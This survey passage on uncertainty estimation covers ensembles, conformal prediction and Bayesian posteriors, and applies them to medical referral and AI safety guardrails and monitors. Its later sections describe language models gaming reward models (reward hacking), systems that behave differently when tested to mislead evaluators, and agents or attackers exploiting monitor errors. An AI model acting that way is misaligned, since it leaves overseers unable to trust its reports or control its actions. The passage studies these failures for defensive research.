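If samplers are judged by measured performance, they should be held to the same standard as methods that don't use a posterior. Pragmatists judge all uncertainty estimates this way. Users want probabilities that match observed frequencies, a warning when an input is unusual, or a guaranteed error rate, and several simpler methods aim at these directly, without a prior over weights.

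Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) made the best-known case for ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They pointed out that the quality of a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty estimates depends on how crude the approximation is and whether the prior is right, and that a prior chosen for convenience can produce unreasonable estimates. They proposed training several ordinary networks and averaging their predictions.

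### Deep ensembles

The members of a deep ensemble share one architecture, and each trains on the whole training set to optimize a proper scoring rule such as log-likelihood. They differ only in their random initial weights and the order of their training examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five members. They optionally add a copy of each training example, shifted slightly in a direction that raises the loss, so that predictions change smoothly around the data. The members never interact, so five machines can train them in parallel.

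For classification, the ensemble averages the members' probabilities, just as a Bayesian neural network averages over its samples. For regression, each member m outputs a mean μ_m and a noise variance σ_m², and the M members together give

$$\mu_*=\frac1M\sum_{m}\mu_m,\qquad \sigma_*^2=\frac1M\sum_{m}\big(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\big)-\mu_*^2 .$$

This variance is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts described earlier.

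An ensemble of five networks takes five times the computing power of one, both in training and in use, so it matters whether a single larger network would do as well. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) has some evidence on this from networks pretrained to make predictions about a new table of data in one pass. At every size, ensembles had a better log-likelihood than their average member, by about 2 to 3%. The inequality in the previous section guarantees this kind of improvement, so the more informative result is that, on tables of 1,000 rows, an ensemble roughly matched a single network of the next size up. The better choice then depends on how much more computing power the larger network needs. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies ensembles to El Niño forecasts, adds that in practice an ensemble tends to beat even its best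 member, which the inequality does not guarantee.

### Why separately trained members disagree

Older ensemble methods often made their members differ by training them on different data. In bagging, each member trains on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set, so it gets only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, because networks do better with more data. They also found that random initial weights and shuffling the data made the members different enough without bagging.

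Random starts work because the loss has many separate valleys, and a network's starting point determines which one it ends up in. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared the predictions of networks from different starts with those of networks saved along a single training run. Different starts led to quite different functions, while networks from one run made similar predictions even when their weights had moved far apart. Saving several networks from one run takes less compute than training each from a new start, but it gives a less varied ensemble.

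This explains the disagreement without showing that it measures ignorance. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, approached that question without a prior. They reweighted the training examples at random many times, trained several networks on each version, and split the resulting mutual information in two:

$$I_{\text{total}} = I_{\text{resampling}} + I_{\text{seeds}} .$$

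The first term reflects how much predictions would change with a different sample of data, and the second reflects how much they change with the random seed. A plain ensemble can estimate only the second, because its members are all trained on the same data.

The second term was larger across the classification tasks tested, and ensembles captured it, which would explain why they do well. The proof that the total approaches the Bayesian mutual information assumes that the data determine a single best weight setting. Neural networks violate this assumption because reordering the hidden units gives a different weight setting that fits the data equally well, so for them the argument depends on the experiments.

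An ensemble can miss epistemic uncertainty that the posterior would capture. In logistic regression with a little weight decay, the loss has a single minimum, so every member ends at the same weights. The ensemble then shows no epistemic uncertainty, even after training on only three examples, when the posterior would be wide.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects the probabilities of a single trained network. It divides every class score z_k by one positive number T before applying the softmax:

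$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

The user picks the T that gives the best log-likelihood on labelled examples held back from training. A T above 1 makes the network less confident. With two classes and a score difference of 4, T = 2 lowers the predicted class's probability from 0.98 to 0.88. The predicted class never changes, and the correction adds almost no computation.

Temperature scaling can correct average overconfidence on familiar data, but it divides the logits for every input by the same number, T. With two classes, this leaves the ranking of predictions by confidence unchanged, so it doesn't help identify likely errors. It also doesn't stop confidence from growing far from the data. With T = 2, a ReLU network whose probability reached 0.99995 at twenty units of distance will reach the same probability at forty.

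### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the true label. It works on top of any classifier (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026, *probly*), so it also works with an ensemble or a Bayesian neural network.

In the split version, the user holds back n labelled examples for calibration and chooses a tolerated error rate α. Each calibration example gets a score s_i = 1 − p(y_i | x_i), which is high when the classifier gave the true label a low probability. The threshold q is the k-th smallest score, and the set for a new input x contains every label that scores no higher:

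$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,\qquad C(x)=\{y:\;1-p(y\mid x)\le q\}.$$

Suppose there are nine calibration photographs, with scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, and the user tolerates an error rate of 20%. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.60, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.40. If the classifier gives a new photograph 0.55 for dog, 0.42 for wolf and 0.03 for fox, the set is {dog, wolf}. If the user wanted 95% coverage instead, k would be 10, which is more than the number of scores, so the set would have to include every label.

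The guarantee is

$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

The coverage guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it falls among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This holds even if the classifier is bad, though a bad classifier produces large sets.

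The probability is an average over inputs. Suppose one photograph in ten shows a husky in snow, and the sets contain the true label for 8% of those and 88% of the rest. Overall coverage is the promised 80% (0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 88%), though the sets are nearly useless for huskies in snow. The user could calibrate separately on huskies in snow, but only after noticing the problem and collecting labelled examples. If the classifier is then used in a place where half the photographs show huskies in snow, the data are no longer exchangeable, and coverage drops to 48%.

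The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With nine calibration examples and no tied scores, the actual coverage of an 80% procedure has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across calibration sets. With 999 examples, the standard deviation is about 1.3 points.

### Evidential networks

Evidential networks try to report epistemic uncertainty in one pass. For K classes, the network outputs a non-negative amount of "evidence" e_k for each class, which defines a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities:

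$$\alpha_k=e_k+1,\qquad S=\sum_k\alpha_k,\qquad \bar p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}.$$

Here p̄_k is the predicted probability and u is the epistemic uncertainty. With two classes and no evidence, the prediction is 0.5 and u is 1. With 49 units of evidence for each class, the prediction is still 0.5, but u is 0.02. So in principle the network could distinguish an unfamiliar breed from a blurred photograph.

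The difficulty is in training, because a label gives the correct class but not how confident the prediction should have been. One common objective is the expected loss over class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet. For photographs that are equally likely to show a dog or a wolf, this loss is 1.44 bits for α = (1, 1) and 1.04 bits for α = (10, 10), and it keeps falling towards 1 bit as the evidence grows. Training therefore pushes the network towards higher evidence, however few such photographs it was trained on. If the objective instead scores only the average prediction p̄, the total evidence does not affect the loss.

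Some designs add a penalty, λ times the KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet with every α_k = 1. With this penalty, a network flexible enough to fit each kind of input separately minimizes the expected-loss objective when its total evidence is 1/λ. If λ = 0.1, that total is 10 whether the network trained on ten such photographs or ten thousand, so the designer's choice of λ determines how much ignorance the network reports. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued in 2022 that losses of this type do not reward a network for representing its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. In a later benchmark on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Hofman, Hüllermeier and colleagues found two evidential methods worse than a single ordinary network at choosing which predictions to withhold.

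### Distance-aware networks

Another single-pass approach is to measure how far an input lies from the training data. A method called DUQ learns a center e_c for each class and compares it with the features f(x) that the network computes from the input. In simplified form, its confidence in class c is

$$K_c(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert f(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The confidence is 0.61 at a distance of σ from the center and 0.01 at 3σ. A softmax's confidence can instead increase with distance. Some related methods estimate the density of the training features. Others replace the last layer with a Gaussian process, which reintroduces some Bayesian inference.

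All of them depend on the features. A network that only has to separate dogs from wolves may discard everything else about an image and place a lorry right among the dogs. Designers therefore often try to make the features preserve distances, up to constants a and b:

$$a\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\le b\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

However, the distance between images is a rough guide to how much they differ in meaning, and a husky in snow may still be placed close to the wolves. Gillis and Trappenberg nonetheless rate DUQ and two related methods among the best for detecting unfamiliar inputs, using a fraction of the computation an ensemble needs.

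### Whether ensembles are Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as a non-Bayesian method. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one network in the chosen class is right and averages only because nobody knows which. An ensemble combines networks, so it may do better when no single network is right. Wilson and Izmailov reply that this is true of some ensembles but not of deep ensembles. They argue that the members of a deep ensemble all fit the same architecture to the same data and, like the Bayesian average, settle on one answer as data accumulate.

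Wilson and Izmailov argue that the goal is the predictive distribution, and that an accurate posterior is only a means to it. A second network from the same valley mostly repeats the first one's predictions, so a network from another valley improves the estimate more. On the regression problem where mean-field inference had been overconfident between groups of data points, an ensemble of 50 networks came much closer than mean-field inference to a reference built from 200 HMC chains. Mean-field inference is a weak baseline, though. Wilson and Izmailov also improved on plain ensembles by fitting a SWAG bell curve around each member and sampling from it. The gain was clearest on heavily blurred images, and it suggests that taking a single network from each valley misses useful variation within the valley.

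D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, object that nothing makes the members of a plain ensemble spread out as the posterior does, or even keeps them apart. They add a force that pushes members away from one another:

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\varepsilon\Big(\nabla\log p(w_i\mid D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{w_i}k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)}\Big),\qquad k(w,w')=e^{-\lVert w-w'\rVert^2/h}.$$

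The first term pulls each member towards a peak of the posterior. The second estimates how crowded the members are and pushes them towards emptier regions, over a distance set by h. The two forces balance when the members are distributed like the posterior, but the proof holds only for infinitely many members. Five members in a space of millions of dimensions provide very little information about crowding.

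Even when the force pushes two members' weights apart, they can also compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore built a second version that compares outputs instead of weights. On their small regression problem, only methods that compared outputs reproduced the uncertainty that HMC found between two groups of data points. The plain ensemble was overconfident there, the opposite of what Wilson and Izmailov had found, so neither toy problem shows how ensembles behave in general. On photographs, the plain ensemble was still the best at flagging unfamiliar images by the entropy of its predictions.

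Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, worked out what a plain ensemble does sample from. If the loss has separate minima m_i, and training started anywhere in region Θ_i ends at m_i, then the members follow the distribution

$$Q_\infty=\sum_i Q_0(\Theta_i)\,\delta_{m_i},$$

where Q₀ is the distribution of starting weights and δ_{m_i} puts all its probability on m_i. The weight of each minimum is the chance that a random start falls in its region. Suppose that 70% of starts lead to a valley whose networks output 0.9 for some class, and 30% to a valley whose networks output 0.3, but that the first valley holds only 20% of the posterior probability. A large ensemble will report 0.72, and the Bayesian average is 0.42.

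Wild and colleagues conclude that the ensemble is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word". Adding Langevin noise to each member's training, and running it long enough, would make the members samples from the posterior. But none of the plain, noisy and repulsive ensembles they compared on eight regression data sets won consistently. They attribute this to having far fewer members than minima. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima and 20 members, all three methods left the members near the same minima, because neither the noise nor the repulsion was strong enough to move them away.

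Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, identifies a case in which a plain ensemble does have the same form as the posterior. The case is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, weight decay and exactly as many hidden units as the true function needs. With unlimited data, the posterior and the ensemble's distribution both shrink to equally weighted points, one for each ordering of the units. All these points represent the same function, so no uncertainty remains in the predictions.

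With surplus units, an ensemble fails to match the posterior even with unlimited data. For example, a unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 can be replaced by two units, one with weights of 1 and 1.5 and the other with weights of about 1.73 and 2.60, without changing the network's function or its weight-decay penalty. A continuous range of other splits would work equally well. The posterior covers the whole range, while an ensemble samples only a few points from it. This uncertainty concerns only the weights. With limited data, the posterior also spreads over different functions within each valley, so an ensemble of a few trained networks can miss uncertainty that affects predictions.

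Someone who only needs good average predictions can ignore the dispute and test the candidates, since the mixed results from Wild and colleagues suggest that a method's label won't predict how well it performs. The dispute matters more to someone deciding how to use extra computing power. If most of the useful variety lies between valleys, training more ensemble members is the better choice. Sommer and Rügamer think plain ensembles stop improving too soon, and would use the members as starting points for sampling within each valley.

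In a plain ensemble, the reported uncertainty depends partly on Q₀, the distribution of the initial weights, whereas Bayes' rule derives it from the prior and the data. Changing how the software draws those weights can therefore change the uncertainty even when the data and the stated prior stay the same. Engineers usually choose that scheme to make training stable, not to express a belief. Methods that use the weights themselves are affected even more. In continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another, some methods preserve old knowledge by holding important weights in place, and they judge each weight's importance from its spread. Rügamer found that spread caused by surplus units distorted these estimates and restricted learning too much, and that correcting for it helped the network adapt.

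## Whether uncertainty estimates answer safety questions

A predicted probability improves safety only if it changes what someone does. Suppose a system proposes an action, and a supervisor either approves it or defers to an expert. Approving a harmful action results in a loss of 100, approving a harmless one results in no loss, and deferring results in a loss of 1. If the probability of harm is p, the expected loss from approval is 100p, so the supervisor should approve only if p is below 0.01.

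Suppose that two equally plausible networks put the probability of harm at 0.001 and 0.03. Their average is 0.0155, so approval has an expected loss of 1.55 and the supervisor should defer. With only the first network, the supervisor would have calculated an expected loss of 0.1 and approved.

The networks' disagreement doesn't affect this decision. Expected cost is proportional to p, so averaging the two networks' costs (0.1 and 3) also gives 1.55. If both networks had predicted 0.0155, the supervisor would have made the same choice. For a single decision with fixed costs, only the average prediction matters, so splitting the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts doesn't change the choice.

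The spread matters when the supervisor can gather information first. Suppose a test would reveal which network is right. Half the time it would be the first network, and the supervisor would approve, with an expected loss of 0.1. Otherwise the supervisor would defer, with a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.55, compared with 1 for deferring without the test, so the test is worth up to 0.45. If both networks had given 0.0155, the test would be worth nothing.

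The spread also matters when one harm is as bad as many. Suppose someone approves 100 such actions. If both networks put the probability of harm at 0.0155 for each action, the chance of at least one harm is 79%. If one network puts it at 0.001 and the other at 0.03, the chance is 52%, though the expected number of harms is 1.55 in both cases. A supervisor who doesn't trust the posterior's weights may use a worst-case rule and approve an action only if every plausible network predicts a probability below 0.01. With predictions of 0.001 and 0.015, the supervisor would reject the action under this rule, even though the average (0.008) is below the threshold.

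All these rules depend on probabilities that are accurate near the threshold, which is hard to check when the threshold is low. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approved actions are harmful, a tester needs to see about 300 in a row without harm. If the loss from a harm were 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.0001 and the tester would need about 30,000.

### Referring uncertain cases to people

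In selective prediction, a program decides the cases it is most certain about and refers the rest to a person. It is most often tested on medical images. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark based on a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Networks train on 35,126 photographs and are tested on 42,670 more from the same source, plus 2,929 from India, taken with different equipment. At each referral rate, the program refers that share of the test photographs, most uncertain first, and is scored on the rest. If the uncertainty estimates are useful, accuracy on the rest rises as the program refers more cases.

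Band and colleagues rank cases by total uncertainty because both ambiguous images and gaps in the training data can lead to errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI for Pancreatic Cysts* supports that choice, since total uncertainty gave a more consistent trade-off between accuracy and the number of cases decided automatically than either part alone.

In *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, the program's accuracy on the cases it kept rose from 89.7% to 93.2% when it referred the most uncertain 10% to specialists, and to 95.1% when it referred 20%. At these rates, the program would make 103 errors per 1,000 patients without referral. The first 100 referrals would contain about 42 of those errors and the next 100 about 22, so the second batch takes about twice as much specialist time for each error caught. About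 39 errors would remain among the 800 cases with the lowest uncertainty. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review, warns that reporting only the improved accuracy leaves out this extra work for clinicians.

Overall accuracy can also hide which errors remain. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a classifier on images of the digestive tract at a different resolution from its training images. Keeping only the most confident quarter of its predictions raised accuracy from 68.3% to 85.2%. Most of the gain came from healthy cases. Within that quarter, the classifier identified 98.5% of healthy cases but missed 39% of abnormal ones. The uncertainty estimates were good at picking out patients who were clearly well, which saves work, but a doctor could not have relied on them to catch disease.

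One problem is that entropy doesn't reflect the costs of mistakes. With the costs used above, a patient with a 2% chance of disease should see a specialist, because sending them home has an expected cost of 2 and a referral has a cost of 1. But a prediction of 0.02 has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, so a program that refers the highest entropies first will put this patient near the back of the queue. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) addresses unequal costs for the same retinal disease, where a missed case can lead to loss of sight and a false alarm leads to a follow-up examination. The paper splits epistemic uncertainty into a contribution from each class, to show whether the sampled networks' predictions differ on a dangerous grade or a harmless one. Its classifier uses the low-rank method of Toure and Stephens, with 30 samples per prediction, on a pool of 39,970 photographs.

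Another option is to combine the probability with its variance. In *Adaptive geometric-attention network for two-stage lung nodule segmentation and malignancy classification*, a simulated workflow clears a case without review only if the probability of cancer is below 0.15 and the variance is below 0.05. This removed 38.8% of cases from the radiologists' workload, and the share of cancers missed overall fell from 5.7% to 2.8%. Among the cleared cases, the study reports a missed-cancer rate of 0.3% and an accuracy of 96.7%. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because every cleared case counts as benign, so an accuracy of 96.7% should mean that 3.3% were malignant. No radiologist took part, so the overall gain also depends on how the simulation models their attention.

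### Ensembles of reward models

Training language models is a harder test than medicine, where the cases don't change in response to the classifier. Developers often train a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they will prefer. They then tune the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. This can lead the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly, and the predicted reward then keeps rising while real quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models is a natural remedy, since its members may not all score the same answer too highly.

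Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this remedy in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights, they pretrained five text networks that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 resulting reward models for each task had almost the same accuracy on familiar data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

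The researchers then combined reward models in groups of five. A language model wrote several summaries of a Reddit post, the ensemble picked one, and a larger reward model judged whether it was better than a summary the same language model produced without this selection. Summaries picked by ensembles with separately pretrained members won 90% of these comparisons, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and an average of 85.3% for single reward models. Pretraining five networks takes a lot of compute, but fine-tuning one network five times produces less varied networks, as does saving several networks from one training run.

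Eisenstein and colleagues also tried penalising disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation of the ensemble members' scores from their mean. This helped slightly with some of the smaller reward models, but the plain mean usually performed best or close to it.

Over-optimization persisted under reinforcement learning, which moves the language model much further from its starting point. In the assistant task, about half of the tuned model's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less to get wrong. The ensemble's members all gave these habits high scores, so their disagreement did not reveal the problem. The same failure occurred with the husky in snow, but huskies turn up by chance,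 while reinforcement learning searches for answers that every member overrates.

These results may even overstate how well the ensembles work. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share their errors. A second judge that was not trained on those data detected more over-optimization.

A simple model shows why adding members does not solve the problem. Write member i's score as the true reward r* plus an error b that all members share and an independent error ε_i. The mean score of n members is

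$$\bar r_n=r^*+b+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i .$$

If the independent errors have a standard deviation of 1, averaging reduces it to 0.45 with five members and 0.1 with a hundred, but the shared bias b stays the same. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members have no shared bias, the tuned language model's expected true reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n. If they do share a bias, tuning converges on the model that is optimal for the biased reward.

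*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit when an ensemble of language models evaluated solutions to school mathematics problems. The ensemble's reward was smoother than a single evaluator's. Accuracy improved at first, but late in training it fell while the reward kept rising.

### A bound on the probability of harm

An ensemble average can be wrong when most of its members are wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explore a more cautious rule, which uses the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory compatible with the data. If one of those theories is right, the rule can't underestimate the true probability of harm. A majority vote would approve a dangerous action if most of the theories wrongly predicted that it was safe.

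Real theories are not equally plausible, so the posterior decides which ones get a veto. Rank the theories by posterior probability, and keep each theory i whose probability is at least α times the total for itself and everything ranked above it. Call the resulting set I_α, and the true theory τ*. For any small δ, if α is less than δ times the prior probability of τ*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every proposed action x,

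$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;\max_{i\in I_\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau_i,D).$$

The proof starts from the fact that, when τ* generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior probability never rises in expectation. The reciprocal therefore has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its initial value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of τ* never falls below δ times its prior. Because that bound is greater than α, τ* stays in the set, and the highest prediction in the set is at least as high as τ*'s own.

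The guarantee requires caution. If the true theory has a prior probability of 0.01 and the user accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, α must be below 0.0005. A theory with a posterior probability of only 0.001 can then rule out any action that is dangerous under that theory, even though it would hardly change the average across theories.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a small gambling game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options whose average payoffs depend on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, and a payoff above a set limit causes an explosion that ends the game. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updates its beliefs from the payoffs. A guardrail forbids any option whose estimated probability of explosion exceeds a threshold. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail using the posterior average prevented all explosions when the threshold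 was low but allowed many when it was high. The cautious guardrail with a small α rejected almost every option, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. With intermediate values of α, it performed much like the posterior-average guardrail, sometimes allowing more explosions and sometimes fewer.

Each list has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee once α exceeds about 0.001, which includes the settings that left the agent room to act. Risk also accumulates over a game, even when the risk of each action is limited. If every action in a 25-step game carried a 10% risk of an explosion, the chance of one during the game would be 93%.

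The guarantee requires a countable list of theories, one of which is exactly right and has a prior probability above zero. A Bayesian neural network with a Gaussian prior doesn't meet this condition because each weight setting has probability zero. Rounding the weights makes the list countable, but leaves each setting with so little prior probability that almost any of them could block an action. The user must also define harm and compute the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues list both among their open problems. They also list the problem that an agent might learn to exploit errors in an approximate risk estimate, as language models do with reward models.

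*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* directs its strongest criticism at the requirement that one of the theories be true. If none is, the bound no longer applies, and checking that one is true would require the knowledge of the world that the guarantee was meant to replace. With independent data, the posterior would still settle on the theories closest to the truth, but this doesn't bound the harm, because a theory can predict most observations well and still be wrong about a rare catastrophe.

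### Guardrails and cautious agents since 2024

Bengio and others proposed a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would estimate the risk of another AI's proposed actions and block those whose risk exceeds a threshold. The proposal leaves open whether this would be safe against an agent that hides its goals.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the argument for the predictor at the centre of that system. The predictor would learn to approximate a posterior over statements in ordinary language, from training data that keeps "someone claimed X" separate from "X is true". Its training would never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)),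 by a set amount or more, where p is the probability of harm. This differs from weighing expected harm, because a rise in p from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the log-odds slightly more than a rise from 0.1 to 0.5, though the second adds about 44 times as much expected harm.

Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

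R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same loss, and C_bad is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were 1,000, the bound would be their product, one in a thousand. R_shell could plausibly be small because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, which random errors rarely produce. C_bad could plausibly be small too, since training doesn't reward such coordination, but the theorem takes C_bad as an assumption and doesn't supply a value. The theorem also defines danger relative to the exact posterior, so a predictor that matches the posterior counts as safe even when it misses a hazard that the data don't reveal.

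Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, build caution into the agent's prior. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior allows for a reward as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from an untried scheme and a lot to lose. When the value it predicts falls to −1 or below, the program hands control to a trusted mentor, such as a human operator. For example, if L is 199 and the agent expects either a reward of 1 forever or −199 forever, the program hands over control when the probability of −199 forever reaches 0.01. This rule uses the posterior average, and the caution comes from the size of the imagined loss.

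The agent provably ends up doing about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, while calling on mentors less and less often. Its own optimizing also provably never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it. This guarantee may not cover a harm that takes a long description to specify, and it doesn't rule out harms that a mentor causes first. The proofs also require the true environment to be among those the agent considers. The strongest version uses a prior over all computable environments, which no computer can calculate exactly.

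### The objection that calibration leaves goals untouched

Marius Hobbhahn began a doctorate in Bayesian machine learning because he believed it would help make AI safe, but he came to doubt this. In *What is the role of Bayesian ML for AI alignment/safety?*, Hobbhahn (2022) gave two practical reasons. Bayesian versions of new systems appear years after the systems themselves, and simpler methods such as ensembles give uncertainty estimates that are as good or better. A third reason for doubt is that even a perfect estimate showing that a powerful system has the wrong goals wouldn't correct those goals.

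The decision rule at the start of this section requires both a probability and a measure of how bad the outcome would be, and calibration concerns only the probability. A system may correctly predict a 3% chance that an action will injure someone and take the action anyway, because its objective doesn't penalize injuries. Better calibration would make such a system more effective at pursuing that objective.

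Hobbhahn's later overview, *The role of Bayesian ML in AI safety*, names deception and inner alignment as the largest long-run risks. Inner alignment is the problem of making the goals a system acquires in training match the objective its developers trained it on. Deception weakens the evidence from calibration, because a system that can tell when it is being tested could give accurate probabilities in the test and misleading ones later. The reported probabilities also may not reveal the computation behind them. The overview also notes that a large system built from Bayesian parts need not behave like a Bayesian as a whole. Hobbhahn still considers probability the right way to reason about the world, but recommends that fewer than 1% of safety researchers work on Bayesian machine learning.

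Some commenters on the 2022 post defended a narrower role for uncertainty estimates. One, Vanessa, noted that several safety proposals use confidence thresholds to avoid catastrophic errors, as the guardrails above do. Sebastian Farquhar, who had begun a doctorate with the same hope and shared the doubts, observed that many feared failures involve a system generalizing wrongly from its training. Uncertainty estimates could help with these failures if they rise in unfamiliar situations. They help much less against a system that understands the situation but has different goals. The guardrail proposals try to address this by having a separate predictor make the estimates, so that safety depends less on the agent's goals. The predictor must then remain reliable even though the agent may be looking for its mistakes.

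### When the evaluator is uncertain

Hobbhahn's objection concerns the system being examined. People who look for bad goals or deception in it rely on other tools, such as test suites, reward models and monitors that read an agent's actions. These tools can also be unreliable outside the conditions they were designed for. Suppose a monitor was trained on known kinds of sabotage and assigns a new kind a harm probability of 0.001. Under the rule above, the action goes ahead. A monitor that detected that the action was unlike its training examples would defer. Measuring misalignment doesn't fix it, but a developer who relies on the result to decide whether to release a system needs to know how reliable that result is.

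Test suites have the same problem in a simpler form. If an evaluator runs 300 scenarios and sees no deception, the result supports a deception rate below 1% in similar scenarios but provides little evidence about other kinds.

Most research on calibration asks whether a model knows when its own answers are unreliable, and direct tests of evaluators are rare. One method that could carry over comes from Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues, in *Identifying Trust Regions of Bayesian Neural Networks*, who look for the regions of input space where a network's stated uncertainty matches its errors. For each region with enough test data, they compute

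$$T=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{(y_s-\mu_s)^2}{\sigma_s^2},$$

where y_s is one of S measured values, and μ_s and σ_s² are the predicted mean and variance. T should be close to 1. With 50 test points and a 1% significance level, a value above 1.59 indicates overconfidence or bias, and one below 0.56 indicates error bars that are too wide. The demonstrations use two regression problems with a single input each. Applying the idea to a monitor would take labelled examples from every region of interest, and the most worrying behaviour is the kind for which nobody has examples yet.

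The experiments with reward models are the most direct evidence so far, because a reward model is an evaluator. Disagreement between separately pretrained reward models revealed many unreliable scores, but not the errors that the models shared.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies monitors that can block an AI agent's action before it takes effect. Conformal calibration can guarantee a limit on the rate of missed harms, but a monitor may meet the limit by blocking everything. It has to do so when there are too few calibration examples, as with the nine photographs earlier. A monitor needs at least 99 known harmful actions to guarantee that it misses at most 1% of them without blocking everything. Ray also shows that calibration on ordinary data may not hold against an attacker who can change how an action looks to the monitor. Even without an attacker, blocking an action changes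 what the agent proposes next, so error rates measured on recordings of an unmonitored agent may not hold once the monitor is on.

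## Whether the computed posterior is accurate and encodes sensible beliefs

The theorems behind the guardrails in the previous section, like much of the theory of Bayesian neural networks, refer to the exact posterior. When such a network gives bad uncertainty estimates, the sampler may have approximated the posterior poorly, or the posterior itself may be a poor guide because the prior or the likelihood is wrong. More computing power can fix the first problem but not the second, because it only makes the approximation to the posterior more accurate.

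### Sampling with 512 processors

Telling the two apart requires getting as close to the exact posterior as computing allows. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried this with HMC. They spread the training data over 512 TPUs, Google's processors for machine learning, and computed every gradient on the whole training set. One of their two main networks was ResNet-20-FRN, a 20-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The other was a CNN-LSTM that labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

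Izmailov and colleagues changed the usual image classifier so that its posterior would be well defined. Most such networks use batch normalization, which rescales values using statistics from the whole mini-batch. The output for one photograph then depends on the others in the batch, so the likelihood is no longer a product over separate examples. The team instead used a method that rescales each photograph on its own. They also left out data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images.

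Izmailov and colleagues simulated each HMC path for a time of πα/2, where α is the prior's standard deviation. If the posterior were a Gaussian with standard deviation α in every direction, each weight would oscillate, and this time would be a quarter of its period. The new position would then depend only on the random kick, not on the old position. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, drawing one sample of the image classifier's weights took 70,248 steps.

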